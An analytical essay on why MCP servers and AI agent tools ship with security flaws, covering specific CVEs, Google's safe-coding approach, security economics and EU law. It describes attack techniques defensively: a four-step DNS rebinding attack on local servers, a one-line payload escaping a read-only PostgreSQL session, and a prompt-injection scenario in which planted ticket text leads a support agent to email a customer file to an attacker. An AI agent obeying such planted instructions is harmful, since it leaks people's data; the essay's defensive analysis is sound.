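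Oliveira and Fiser found signs of AI-written code in 42.6% of the vulnerable repositories, about 29 of 68. These signs included emoji in source files, decorative boxes, needless comments and an unusual number of error-handling blocks. The figure should be compared with the share among all repositories, which they put at "at least 20%". If both numbers are right and count the same thing, signs of AI-written code were up to about twice as common in the vulnerable repositories as in the whole collection.

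They may not count the same thing. The 20% is a cautious reading of several separate tallies:

| Sign | Share of all repositories |
|---|---|
| A file with more than ten error-handling blocks | 8.3% |
| The same test with the threshold lowered to five | about 19% |
| Emoji in source code | 19.3% |
| Decorative boxes | 23.6% |
| Unused imports | 50.3% |

Oliveira and Fiser do not state which rule they used to get the 42.6%. If any one of these signs was enough for a repository to qualify, at least 50.3% of all repositories would qualify, because unused imports alone reach that level. Vulnerable repositories would then show signs of AI less often than the rest. Under a stricter rule, the share for all repositories could be near 20% or below, and vulnerable repositories would show signs of AI more often. Applying the same rule to both groups would settle whether they differ.

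The repositories' records suggest the opposite. GitHub lists some AI programs as contributors, and these were active in 8.3% of all the repositories but only 3% (2 of 68) of the vulnerable ones. The general rate would predict five or six, so the difference could be due to chance. The records also don't identify AI-written code that people submit under their own names.

Even if the doubling were real, its cause would be unclear. Larger repositories are more likely to contain both a flaw and an emoji. People who rely heavily on a model might also have made the most mistakes without it. And the signs of model use describe a whole repository, so the flaw may be in a part that a person wrote.

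The password experiments suggest a better test. Researchers could ask a current model for the same MCP server many times, add a sentence about security to half of the requests, and count the confirmed flaws in each half. If adding the sentence eliminated most of the flaws, the model would resemble the students who knew how to store passwords securely but did not until asked. If it made little difference, the model would either lack the knowledge or be unable to apply it to an unfamiliar program.

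Models readily report possible flaws when told to look for them. Oliveira and Fiser's first agent raised many false alarms because it flagged every potential problem, despite instructions not to. An expert has to sort such results, and a hobbyist publishing a first server may not have one to ask.

### Flaws in Anthropic's own tools

If ignorance were the main cause, developers with plenty of security knowledge would rarely ship these flaws. Anthropic employs security specialists, yet its Git server had three such flaws, each slightly different, that He and colleagues list as critical.

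CVE-2025-68143 concerned `git_init`, a tool that creates a new repository. The tool accepted any folder the server could reach, and once a folder contained a repository, the server's other tools could work on it. Anthropic had intended the server only for existing repositories, so it removed the tool. The mistake was offering a capability the product did not need, which a developer could question without knowing about a specific attack.

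The programmers behind the code affected by CVE-2025-68145 had clearly thought about the risk, since they included a setting that confined the server to one repository. But each tool call also named a repository, and according to He and colleagues, the server did not correctly check that name against the setting. A caller could therefore reach repositories outside the limit. The corrected version checks the path before carrying out the operation.

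CVE-2025-68144 was the unchecked argument that Git could read as an option. The repaired server rejects values that begin with a hyphen and confirms that the value refers to a real branch or commit. The attack needs no semicolon, so it does not look like textbook command injection, just as the negative number in the review experiment did not look like SQL injection. A programmer who had learned to watch for the textbook attack could have read the line several times and seen nothing wrong. There is no public record of what Anthropic's programmers were thinking, but most of the reviewers in that experiment missed this kind of flaw.

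MCP Inspector, Anthropic's program for testing MCP servers, had a different kind of problem. It consists of a page in the developer's browser and a helper program on the same computer that launches the server under test. The helper is meant to launch programs, but before version 0.14.1 it did not check who had sent a request, so a request from elsewhere, including one from a malicious web page, could make it run a command. Anthropic fixed this vulnerability, CVE-2025-49596, by making the helper require a new secret token for each session and check where requests came from.

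A defender of the ignorance view can answer that a company's programmers may not know what its specialists know. Specialists who could have spotted all four flaws may never have read the code of a small connector or a testing tool. That is a fair reply, but it explains the flaws by whether the right person looked at the code rather than by what people knew. It also makes training a less promising remedy, because even a well-trained programmer would have had to consider a hostile caller at each of these places every time the code changed. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* argues that such vigilance cannot scale.

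Ignorance explains the Inspector flaw least well. Programmers routinely require a password or token before a program accepts commands over a network, but they leave it out on their own machines because it gets in the way. He et al. likewise interpret four other flaws in agent software, including shared secrets written into the code and the crafted-link flaw in Dive, as cases where the makers put off security for easy setup or local convenience.

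## The view that unsafe functions and defaults cause the flaws

Around 2014, Google's security engineers were finding tens of cross-site scripting flaws a year in each large web application such as Gmail. Teaching programmers the rules had not stopped the flaws, and reviews and scanners caught only some of them. The engineers came to believe that the flaws were mostly due to the tools programmers used. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* describes an application's security as largely "an emergent property of the developer ecosystem that produced it", meaning the languages, libraries, frameworks and build systems its programmers work with. If that is right, the same programmers will produce far fewer flaws with safer tools.

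### Conditions that depend on distant code

In *Safe Coding*, Christoph Kern (2025), one of those engineers, gives a more exact account of how tools lead to flaws. The account starts with the risky operation, a function that is safe only if the programmer first ensures some condition. Reading item `i` of a list in C is safe only if that item exists. Running a database query is safe only if the query contains no untrusted text. Kern prefers "risky" to "unsafe" because the operation does no harm when the condition holds.

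Checking the condition can be hard because it may depend on code elsewhere in the program. Suppose a programmer on a large C++ project notices that the program never releases a block of memory, and adds a line that releases it. Another part of the program, which the programmer has never read, still uses the block after that line runs. The new line looks sensible and nobody has touched the old code, but the program now has a use-after-free bug.

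A function that uses a risky operation can become risky itself. In Kern's example, `getWidgetsBy(criterion)` joins its argument into an SQL query, so it is safe only if every caller passes trusted text, although nothing in its name shows this. Programmers may call it from all over the application, often with text they received from another function. To know whether the query is safe, someone has to trace every route by which text could reach it, and do so again whenever the code changes.

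Agents increase this distance. The branch name that reached Anthropic's Git server came from a model, and whether it was hostile depended on the model's input, which no one could determine from the server's code. The developer's only safe option was to assume the name was hostile and check it, but the programming language treats a branch name like any other text, so nothing prompted the developer to do so.

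### The arithmetic of vigilance

Suppose a program contains 1,000 risky calls and its programmers handle each one correctly 99.5% of the time. On average, they will leave 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 flaws. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the program has no flaws is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

| Risky calls handled correctly | Average flaws in 1,000 calls | Chance of no flaws |
|---|---|---|
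| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The success rates in the table are invented, but they illustrate how rare mistakes must be. For a 95% chance of a clean program, the programmers could average at most one mistake in about 19,500 calls.

Real mistakes are not independent. A programmer who misunderstands a rule may break it fifty times, and people paste the same bad line into several files. This clustering leaves the average at five flaws per program but makes a program with no flaws more likely, because the flaws are concentrated in fewer programs.

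Most MCP servers are far smaller than this. If a server has 20 risky calls, each with the same 99.5% chance of being handled safely, it has about a 90% chance of containing no flaw, so its author could reasonably conclude that being careful works. But about 950 of every 10,000 such servers would have at least one flaw.

In an earlier article, Kern accepts that when a few people write a few thousand lines in a short time, they make fewer mistaken assumptions about each other's code, and an expert can read all of it. The argument from distant code is therefore weaker for a typical MCP server than for Gmail. The simpler complaint, that a function which accepts any text will accept hostile text, still applies.

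### Safe abstractions

Kern's remedy is to put every risky operation inside a safe abstraction, a module that guarantees the operation is safe whatever callers pass in.

The most direct way to give such a guarantee is to check the condition immediately before the operation. Java, Go and Rust do this when a program reads from a list. If a program tries to read the twelfth item of a ten-item list, the language raises an error instead of reading whatever is in memory there. The bug remains and may stop the program, but an attacker can't use it to read secrets.

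Anthropic's repair to its Git server, which now checks branch names before using them, was this kind of fix. To turn the check into a safe abstraction, a programmer could create a type, say `BranchName`, that only the check can produce, and make every function that runs Git require one. Someone who added a new tool later could not forget the check, because the program would not accept plain text in place of a `BranchName`.

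If every risky operation in a program sits inside a correct module of this kind, the rest of the program cannot cause these flaws, however carelessly people write it. Experts therefore need to review only the modules. At the earlier success rate of 99.5% per call, cutting 1,000 risky calls to five raises the chance of no flaws from 0.7% to 97.5%, and expert review should raise it further.

### TrustedSqlString and SafeHtml

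A check at the last moment does not work for SQL injection. When the query arrives at the database library, it is one string of characters with no record of which parts the programmer wrote and which came from a stranger. Google's solution was to keep that record in the type of the value. Its query functions refuse ordinary text and accept only a `TrustedSqlString`, which a program can build only from trusted pieces, such as text that a programmer typed into the source code. In simplified form:

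```
query = TrustedSqlString("SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE name = ?")
query.append(" AND city = ?")        # accepted: fixed text
database.run(query, [name, city])

query.append(" AND city = " + city)  # rejected: city is not fixed text
```

The compiler, which translates the source code into a runnable program, rejects the last line. The programmer therefore has to use a parameterised query, where the visitor's city can reach the database only through the question-mark placeholder. This works even if the programmer has never heard of SQL injection.

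Languages enforce the rule in different ways. In Go, the module can require text to have a private type. The compiler automatically converts fixed text to that type but will not convert a variable, and code outside the module cannot force a conversion because it cannot name the type. Java does not support this method, so Google adds a check to the build process.

A determined programmer can still bypass this method. Kern describes a function that rebuilds hostile text one character at a time from a table of fixed one-letter strings. The compiler would accept the result as trusted. Kern says this has not been a significant problem at Google, because nobody writes such a function by accident and the method is meant to protect well-meaning programmers from their mistakes.

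Web pages need a more permissive type than database queries do, because a query can leave a placeholder for the visitor's text, while a page has to contain the text itself. A `SafeHtml` value may therefore include a visitor's text if a template or function has made it harmless. Google's frameworks require this type wherever text becomes part of a page, including in the server's response and in `innerHTML`, a browser property that scripts can use to change the page.

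This scheme left a gap in the browser, where `innerHTML` normally accepts any text, regardless of the framework's rules. Google therefore proposed Trusted Types, a web standard that moves the check into the browser. When a site turns on enforcement, the browser rejects ordinary text wherever it could become a script and accepts only values that the site's approved code has produced.

Google's build process blocks direct use of risky operations, because safe alternatives would help little if programmers could keep calling the old functions. The error message can point to the safe alternative. A team that needs a risky operation must ask security experts to exempt its module, and the experts are supposed to read the whole module first. Kern considers these build errors better guidance than a training course because they reach programmers when they need the guidance and can't be forgotten. Kern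 suggests that a small project can block forbidden functions with a simple text search before each change goes in.

### What happened at Google

By 2024, XSS flaws had fallen from tens a year in each large application to low single digits across all the applications built on the new frameworks. Kern reported in 2025 that, over the past several years, hundreds of applications on those frameworks had together averaged less than one XSS report a year, and that Google Photos, which has used the frameworks from the start, had never had one. Nobody had reported an SQL injection in more than a decade in the hundreds of applications that use the restricted database functions.

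All of these figures come from Google, and Kern, who helped develop the method, does not publish the yearly counts behind them. The figures count reported flaws, so they could fall because people stopped looking, though that seems unlikely because Google pays outsiders who find flaws in its products. Other things also changed over the same decade, including browsers and scanners, and Google did not keep a set of similar applications without the method for comparison.

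Part of Google's remaining XSS risk comes from older components that it has not yet rewritten and has exempted from the rules. If better scanners or more alert programmers had caused the fall in XSS flaws, the exempt code should have improved as well. A fall from tens per application to a handful in total is also hard to attribute to training, which the company had already tried. Safer functions and defaults are the most likely explanation, even allowing for Google being the source of the account.

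Other organisations may not be able to repeat the result. Google controls its whole codebase and can reject any change that breaks the rules. Its security team can improve hundreds of applications by rewriting a framework they share. An individual who publishes an MCP server over a weekend has no build process to block unsafe code. Parameterised queries had been available for decades without ending SQL injection, so the important step at Google was probably removing the unsafe function, which requires someone with the authority to do it.

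The languages matter too, because types give weaker protection in Python and TypeScript. Kern notes that TypeScript deliberately allows a value's type to differ from its declared type, and that dynamic languages often protect a module's private data only by naming convention. Python has had a type for fixed text, `LiteralString`, since 2022, but it has an effect only if the programmer runs a separate type checker.

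Agent software offers one comparison that supports the theory. The 24 flaws that He and colleagues collected include command injections, which Python and TypeScript permit, but no memory-safety bugs, which those languages largely prevent. Node.js, which runs most TypeScript servers, has a function called `execFile` that takes a command's arguments as a list, but it also has one with the shorter name `exec` that passes a single string to the command interpreter. The same people wrote the code with the same knowledge and deadlines, so carelessness alone does not easily explain why one kind of flaw appears and the other does not. Kern reports a similar effect in Android, where memory-safety bugs declined after the team began writing new code in safer languages such as Rust.

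### A protection left off by default

A default can expose users even when the programmer made no coding mistake, as happened with the default setting for DNS rebinding protection in the official MCP TypeScript SDK.

DNS is the system that translates a site's name into the numerical address of a computer. Browsers normally stop a page from reading replies from other sites, and they tell sites apart by name, not by numerical address. An attacker can exploit this in four steps:

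1. A developer who has an MCP server running on a laptop opens a page at `evil.example`. The browser looks up the name and loads the page from the attacker's computer.
2. The attacker changes the DNS record so that `evil.example` now points to `127.0.0.1`, the address that every computer uses for itself.
3. A script on the page sends a second request to `evil.example`. The browser looks up the name again and connects to the laptop's own MCP server.
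4. The name has not changed, so the browser treats the reply as coming from the same site and lets the script read it.

The script can then call the server's tools as if it were the developer's own AI application. A local server can prevent this with a simple check. Every web request includes a Host header, a line containing the site name from the requested URL. The server can reject any request in which that name is `evil.example` instead of `localhost`.

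The SDK already contained this defence, in a setting called `enableDnsRebindingProtection`. Someone working on it had therefore understood the attack and written code to stop it, so ignorance is a poor explanation. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025), the flaw exposed people who ran a server on their own machine over HTTP without a login and without that setting enabled. Servers that used the STDIO transport were safe. The advisory notes that MCP's guidance already recommended against running local HTTP servers without a login. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail* records that GitHub rated the flaw 7.6 out of 10 and classified it as an insecure default.

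A developer could thus have written correct code against the SDK's interface and still have left tools open to any web page. In Kern's terms, starting a local server was a risky operation, and its safety depended on a setting the developer might never have heard of.

According to the advisory, version 1.24.0 turned the protection on for servers created with `createMcpExpressApp()` that listen only on the local machine. Developers who set up Express, a popular web framework, without that function still have to add the check themselves. He and colleagues describe the fix more broadly, as enabling the protection in the SDK's transport layer. The documentation for the SDK's next version, Model Context Protocol's *middleware/hostHeaderValidation*, likewise describes the check for Fastify, another web framework, as a function that developers can attach to a server.

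The same flaw then turned up in other official SDKs. The Go version had it until release 1.4.0 (OSV's *CVE-2026-34742*), and the Ruby version did not check where requests came from until release 0.23.0 (Rapid7's *CVE-2026-63118*). The Go fix went further than the TypeScript one. According to Mondoo's *GHSA-xw59-hvm2-8pj6*, the SDK's standard request handlers now have the protection on by default, so developers no longer have to pick the right function to get it.

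He and colleagues blame this kind of recurrence more on gaps in the protocol's specification than on isolated errors by developers. They argue that many applications will lack a protection if each has to add its own, whereas one fix in an SDK reaches every project that updates. But a written requirement may not be enough. Before version 0.25.0, the server product described in Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* gave users no way to check the Host header, although MCP carries a warning that servers should validate where requests come from to guard against DNS rebinding. The new version added a setting for permitted hosts, but its default value, `*`, permits all of them. The makers did not want to break existing installations, so the server prints a warning when it starts instead of restricting hosts by default.

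### SQL injection in Anthropic's example servers

Anthropic also published a server that connects AI applications to SQLite databases. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* reported in 2025 that this server joined unchecked input into an SQL statement and ran the result. Python's SQLite library accepts parameters, but it also accepts a finished string and cannot determine where that string came from.

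Trend Micro, a security company, illustrated the danger with a customer-support agent. An attacker enters text in a web form that closes the ticket's database entry and starts a second one. The second entry contains instructions for an AI model and has the status "open", so it skips any screening of pending tickets. When an employee asks the agent to work through the open tickets, the model reads the instructions and emails a customer file to the attacker. The old flaw lets the attacker plant a prompt injection where the agent is likely to trust it.

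The flawed code was widely available, but how many people use it is unknown. People had copied it more than 5,000 times on GitHub before Anthropic archived it on 29 May 2025. Trend Micro concludes that the flaw now exists inside thousands of agents, but that doesn't follow from the number of copies. PyPI's *SQLite MCP Server* shows that Anthropic published the server from a repository that also contained its other example servers, so someone who copied the repository may never have run the SQLite one. The count also excludes everyone who installed the finished package without copying the source.

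Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June 2025. Anthropic did not fix it, replying that it was out of scope because the repository was an archived demonstration. The package's last release was in April 2025, and according to its page, no more should be expected.

Anthropic warns in the repository that its servers are "educational examples" and are not ready for production use. That is fair for a demonstration, but Anthropic also says the examples are for developers building their own servers, and such developers learn by copying. The package page also has installation buttons for a popular code editor. An official example works as a default for anyone who starts from it, just as a textbook's unsafe query does for a student.

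A companion server for PostgreSQL, a larger database, shows a different way for a library's design to defeat a programmer who was trying to be safe. Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that the server was supposed to let a model read a database but never change it. It told the database to begin a read-only session, ran the model's query, and then ended the session. The library function that ran the query accepted several commands in one string, as Microsoft's SQL Server had in 1998. An attacker could therefore send this:

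```
COMMIT; DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE;
```

The first command ends the read-only session, and the second deletes every table. The fix took a few lines. If the programmer names the query, the same function treats it as a prepared statement and accepts only one command. This safer option already existed, but the programmer had to know to use it.

Anthropic corrected the PostgreSQL server's source code on the day it archived the project but did not publish a corrected package. In August 2025, people were still downloading the flawed package about 21,000 times a week. Pauly, in *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs*, counted 312,391 downloads in one month of 2026, up from 100,059 in November 2025. Pauly sells a competing product, and automated systems account for some of the downloads. The original design was convincing enough that, months after Datadog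 had shown how to escape the read-only session, Pauly's article assured readers that the session prevents an agent from deleting tables.

### Tools that need open-ended queries

These database servers also show a limit of Kern's remedy. A `TrustedSqlString` can contain only text that the program already trusts, but the tools in both servers exist to run queries that a model composes on the spot, so Google's rule would make them impossible to build. Datadog similarly says that agents often need more open-ended tools than a traditional application would allow, and that the usual advice to parameterise the query does not cover them. Trend Micro's suggested repair for SQLite has the same difficulty, because the caller still supplies the text of the query even though the repair adds parameters and rejects semicolons.

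A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by offering narrower tools, such as one that uses a fixed query to look up a customer by number. If the agent needs to run arbitrary queries, the module has to provide a weaker guarantee than that a programmer wrote the query. For the PostgreSQL server, the guarantee could be that each query is a single command that cannot change data. The database can enforce most of this if the server uses prepared statements and connects through an account without write permission.

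Datadog found that the original server reused its database connections, so even an attacker without write permission could change a connection's settings. Setting the query time limit to one millisecond made later queries fail, including those of other users. The repaired version closes the connection after each call. A safe abstraction for agents is possible here, but someone has to work out exactly what it should guarantee, and no existing database type defines those guarantees.

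### Who builds the safe version

The main objection to Kern's theory is that someone has to pay to build safe defaults. Google had to design the new types, rewrite its frameworks and move old applications over. Kern argues that this was worth the cost, since a small team now supports thousands of programmers and the company spends less on finding and repairing flaws. But Google runs the applications itself, so it receives the savings from its investment.

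The maintainers of a free SDK are in a different position. He and colleagues say a fix at that level brings broad benefits for little extra effort. But most of those benefits go to people who build or use servers, while the maintainers do the work and handle complaints from users whose setups stop working. The makers of the product that permits all hosts by default faced this choice and decided to print a warning. The dispute over whether MCP's own SDKs should restrict the commands they launch is also about who should do the checking. Unsafe tools can explain why programmers keep making the same mistakes, but not why the tools' makers, who usually know of a safer design, keep the old one.

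## The view that makers do not bear the cost of insecure products

The makers of a tool may keep an unsafe design because other people bear the losses when it fails. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, applied this idea to computer security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), which opens with fraud at cash machines. In the US, if a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks spent less on security but had much less fraud.

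This comparison is good evidence for the economic view because the machines did much the same job in each country, while the rules on who paid differed. But it covers only a few countries, and their banks may have differed in other ways.

Anderson generally expects trouble wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails. The maker of an email assistant can check its code for injection flaws, but the user loses the files if an attacker exploits one. An agent that leaks a shop's order records also harms the people named in them, who never chose the agent. Anderson borrows an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which someone might happily spend $100 on software that protects their own computer, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using that computer against Amazon.

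### Why security earns no premium

Harm to customers should matter to makers if customers prefer secure products and will pay for them. Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market to explain why this often fails. In the model, 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each are for sale. Only sellers know which is which, so buyers offer the average value, $2,000. Owners of good cars will not sell at that price, so only lemons are left. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000.

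Suppose two companies sell an agent for answering customers' email, and one spends an extra $50 per customer on checking its code. Buyers might gladly pay the $50 if they could see what it bought, but both products look the same in a demonstration, so they choose the cheaper one. The careful company then has to stop checking or lose sales. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes the conclusion Anderson and Tyler Moore drew in a 2007 paper, that "developers are not compensated for efforts to strengthen their code".

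Buyers of agent software are in at least as weak a position. Cisco's scanner flagged clean MCP servers about as often as flawed ones, so a buyer relying on it would have learned almost nothing. Popularity is a poor guide too, since Bytebot was popular on GitHub despite its command injection flaw.

Akerlof's model fits software imperfectly because a software maker, unlike the seller of a used car, often doesn't know its product's faults. Nothing suggests that Anthropic knew about the flaws in its Git server at release. But a maker decides how hard to look for flaws. If buyers won't pay for the search, it may miss flaws that a few days' work would have revealed.

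Independent evaluators could tell buyers what they cannot see for themselves, provided the evaluators have reason to be strict. Under the Orange Book, an early US scheme, the government evaluated products it would rely on. Under later European and international schemes, vendors chose and paid the evaluator, which encouraged them to look for the most lenient one. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases under the international scheme, the Common Criteria, and did not find its approach satisfactory in any of them.

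### The rush to be first

Anderson also explains why delay is unusually expensive in software. Many products become more useful as more people adopt them, extra copies cost almost nothing, and customers find it hard to switch. Such markets tend to have one dominant company, so entering early can be worth more than entering with a better product. Anderson therefore considers the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many markets.

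A platform also has to attract developers, and security can put them off. Anderson uses this to explain why Windows 95 had little security and why programs could easily bypass the access controls in Windows NT. Mandatory controls would have made programmers' work harder.

MCP fits this description well. The protocol becomes more valuable with each new server and client, its login system is optional, and its TypeScript kit shipped with protection against DNS rebinding turned off. Designers of a young protocol may not have had time to build every protection, but the kit already contained the code for this one. The maintainers more likely left it off for developers' convenience, though nobody has published their discussions of that default.

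Getting it right by version 3 is also harder than it sounds. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to appear on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one. A defender with ten million hours finds about 10,000, which is 1% of the total, so there is only about a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but the stated assumptions produce the lower figures.)

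The model is too pessimistic about well-understood flaws because it treats all bugs as equally hard to find. Attackers and defenders both tend to find the easy bugs first, so they are more likely to find the same ones. Anderson also suggests a solution, removing many bugs with a single fix. If half the dangerous bugs are of one kind, a new compiler might eliminate them all. Kern's safe abstractions work the same way, but someone has to pay for them before any attack has happened.

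### What a month's delay is worth

An invented example shows how these incentives affect a launch. A company is about to release an agent and suspects that it contains a serious flaw. Finding and fixing the flaw would take a month and cost $2 million in lost profit. Releasing the agent now would cause an expected $10 million of harm, which could mean a 10% chance of a $100 million theft. If the company cares only about its own money, it will wait when

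share of the harm it bears × expected harm > cost of delay.

| Share the company bears | Its expected loss if it ships now | Cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 million | $2 million | Ship |
| 20% | $2 million | $2 million | Either |
| 30% | $3 million | $2 million | Wait |

At 5%, shipping leaves the company $1.5 million better off and costs other people an expected $9.5 million. The total expected harm is five times the cost of delay, so waiting would be better overall unless users would gain more than $8 million from getting the agent a month sooner.

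Better tools change the decision as much as liability does. If a safer library cut the delay from a month to a day, waiting would cost about $67,000, and the company would wait even if it bore only 5% of the harm. But if a month's review had only a 50% chance of finding the flaw, waiting would prevent $5 million of expected harm. A company that bore 30% of that harm would save $1.5 million by waiting, which is less than the month's delay would cost, so it would ship.

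Many flaws in agent software are easy to fix. The fix for Anthropic's PostgreSQL server took a few lines, so the effort of repair can hardly explain the flaw. Economics explains such cases better if the main expense is searching for flaws in code that may have none.

The calculation leaves out damage to reputation, which could cost a company more than any court judgment. But a flaw damages a company's reputation only if users hear about it and blame the product. People kept downloading Anthropic's PostgreSQL server in large numbers after Datadog published a flaw in it. That server was free and Anthropic had archived it, so the downloads are weak evidence of how paying customers would react.

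It also leaves out large customers, who can inspect a product before they buy it. Suppose a bank's security review would find the flaw and cost the company a contract worth $2 million in profit. Shipping would then cost an expected $2.5 million even at the 5% share, and the company would wait. Smaller customers would also benefit if they received the same version. Reviews are less useful if the reviewers are lenient. Anderson observes that managers often buy products they know to be inferior from well-known suppliers, because nobody is likely to fire them for it.

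A small maker may also be unable to pay. If a start-up has $1 million and a court holds it responsible for $30 million of harm, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest of the loss. Raising its legal share from 5% to 30% would hardly change how much it could lose.

### When risk starts to look normal

In the argument so far, the company estimates the harm correctly. The security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that makers of AI agents have come to misjudge it. Rehberger's essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red, borrows a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Normalisation of deviance occurs when an organisation breaks a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the breach gradually becomes accepted practice.

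Rehberger argues that agent makers should treat a language model's output as unreliable and untrusted, but instead let it trigger actions with real consequences. Each release without a disaster makes the next step seem acceptable. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledge dangers such as prompt injection and data theft, yet they continue to release agents exposed to them. Rehberger partly attributes this to competition.

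A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger broke apart on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a 5% risk of disaster, there would still have been about a 29% chance (0.95²⁴) of the first 24 all succeeding. An agent maker that has had 24 releases without a known security incident is in a similar position, and it may have missed some thefts, because stealing a file leaves the original in place.

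This complicates the economic remedy. If the company in the example bore 30% of the harm but had convinced itself that the harm would total only $4 million, it would estimate its own loss at $1.2 million and ship. Making it liable would help only after it or a competitor had suffered a loss large enough to make it correct its estimate.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the programmer Simon Willison asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection while there are no headline-grabbing cases of real economic harm. A maker could see the lack of such cases as a reason to ship, since the harm may be small. But past releases can't show whether it will stay small, because attackers have more to gain as agents handle more money and more sensitive files.

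Rehberger describes a pattern but does not measure it. To confirm it, researchers would need records of how a company judged the same risk at successive launches. Vaughan had NASA's internal records, but those of AI companies are mostly private. The theory also covers only part of the problem. It fits a server that passes a model's chosen branch name to Git unchecked, but a server that puts a visitor's text into an SQL query repeats a mistake from the 1990s, which doesn't require a drift in attitudes to AI to explain.

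### What the makers' choices show

A company's security spending before a launch is usually private too, so outsiders have to infer its priorities from its products. The MCP server product that permits every host by default spared its makers complaints about broken installations but left users to bear the harm from an attack. Anthropic's refusal to repair its archived SQLite server and the freelancer's request for extra money to store passwords securely fit the same pattern.

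A maker's warning that an agent may follow hostile instructions gives careful buyers information that Akerlof's buyers lacked, but it also lets the maker argue that the user accepted the risk. Anderson calls this kind of transfer "risk dumping" and considers it one of the main forces behind the design of security systems. A warning shifts the harm without reducing it if the user has no practical way to act on it, as with an email assistant that must read messages from strangers to be useful.

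None of this is direct evidence of a maker's reasoning, and some of the choices have innocent explanations. For example, software companies avoid breaking customers' installations even when security is not involved. A change in who pays for the harm from insecure products would be a better test, and the European Union is making such a change.

### Europe's product rules

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) regulates the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. Its preamble gives a diagnosis close to Anderson's: widespread vulnerabilities, poor security updates, and users who lack the information to choose secure products.

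The first duties took effect on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents, except that the final report is due within a month. Manufacturers report through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform was on version 1.3 by 4 November, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page.

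These duties also cover products that were on sale before the law took effect, including those a maker no longer supports. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the duties depend on what the maker knows, and that makers do not have to search old products for problems. A company that avoids looking therefore has less to report. The reports go to the authorities, not the public, so they do little to help buyers compare agents. In *Get Ready* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects that the reports may still put pressure on companies to fix the flaws.

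The design duties, which start on 11 December 2027, matter more to the economic argument. Products must then go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, according to the text reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025). *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026) adds that makers will have to track the software components they use and provide free security updates, usually for at least five years. Authorities will be able to withdraw a product from the market and fine its maker up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

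Fines of that size could change the launch decision. The company that bears 5% of the harm will wait only if launching carries another $1.5 million in expected costs. The maximum fine of €15 million is about $16.2 million by Stanislavova's conversion, so a 10% chance of receiving it would be just enough. Nobody yet knows how often the authorities will impose fines or how large the fines will be.

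The rule on default settings is well suited to flaws like the DNS rebinding one. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities does not cover an SQL injection flaw that nobody has yet found in a particular product, even though programmers have known about SQL injection for decades. Regulators would have to address such flaws through the broader duty to design products with a level of security that suits their risks.

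Under the Act, most makers will assess their own products, and only higher-risk categories, such as firewalls, need an independent check. Anderson objected to vendors choosing their evaluators, and his objection is even stronger when vendors evaluate their own products. But the Act provides for penalties, and Anderson thought a lack of sanctions had probably contributed to the failures of the Common Criteria.

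Makers are still waiting for the technical standards that will spell out how to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act. In July 2026 the Commission published a draft amendment that would extend the 2026 deadlines for those standards by two months. The Act's own dates did not change (cyberresilienceact.eu, *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back*, 2026).

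The Act may also not cover some agents at all. It covers a maker's online service if a product needs that service to work, as a desktop agent might. Other cloud services fall under a separate directive on the security of organisations, so an agent that people use only through a website could be outside the Act.

### Compensation for victims

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people harmed by an insecure product, which fines do not provide. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The law firm Covington (2025) expects claims to increase. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a manufacturer can be liable for a missing security update for as long as it controls the software.

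Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies to products that go on the market after 8 December, a date lawmakers corrected from the original text. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws. According to Januschewsky, the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December.

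The directive should help with an information gap like the one Akerlof's buyers face, because the maker knows far more about the product than the victim does. Reed Smith explains that courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence and, where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, to presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

The directive's main limit is the kind of harm it covers. It covers psychological injury and the loss or corruption of data, but ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people and not for lost money. ActuIA contrasts this with the bank JPMorgan, which leaves the losses from an AI agent with the customer. In Trend Micro's demonstration, the attacker obtained a copy of a customer file. The original was neither lost nor corrupted, so a victim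 might have no claim under the directive.

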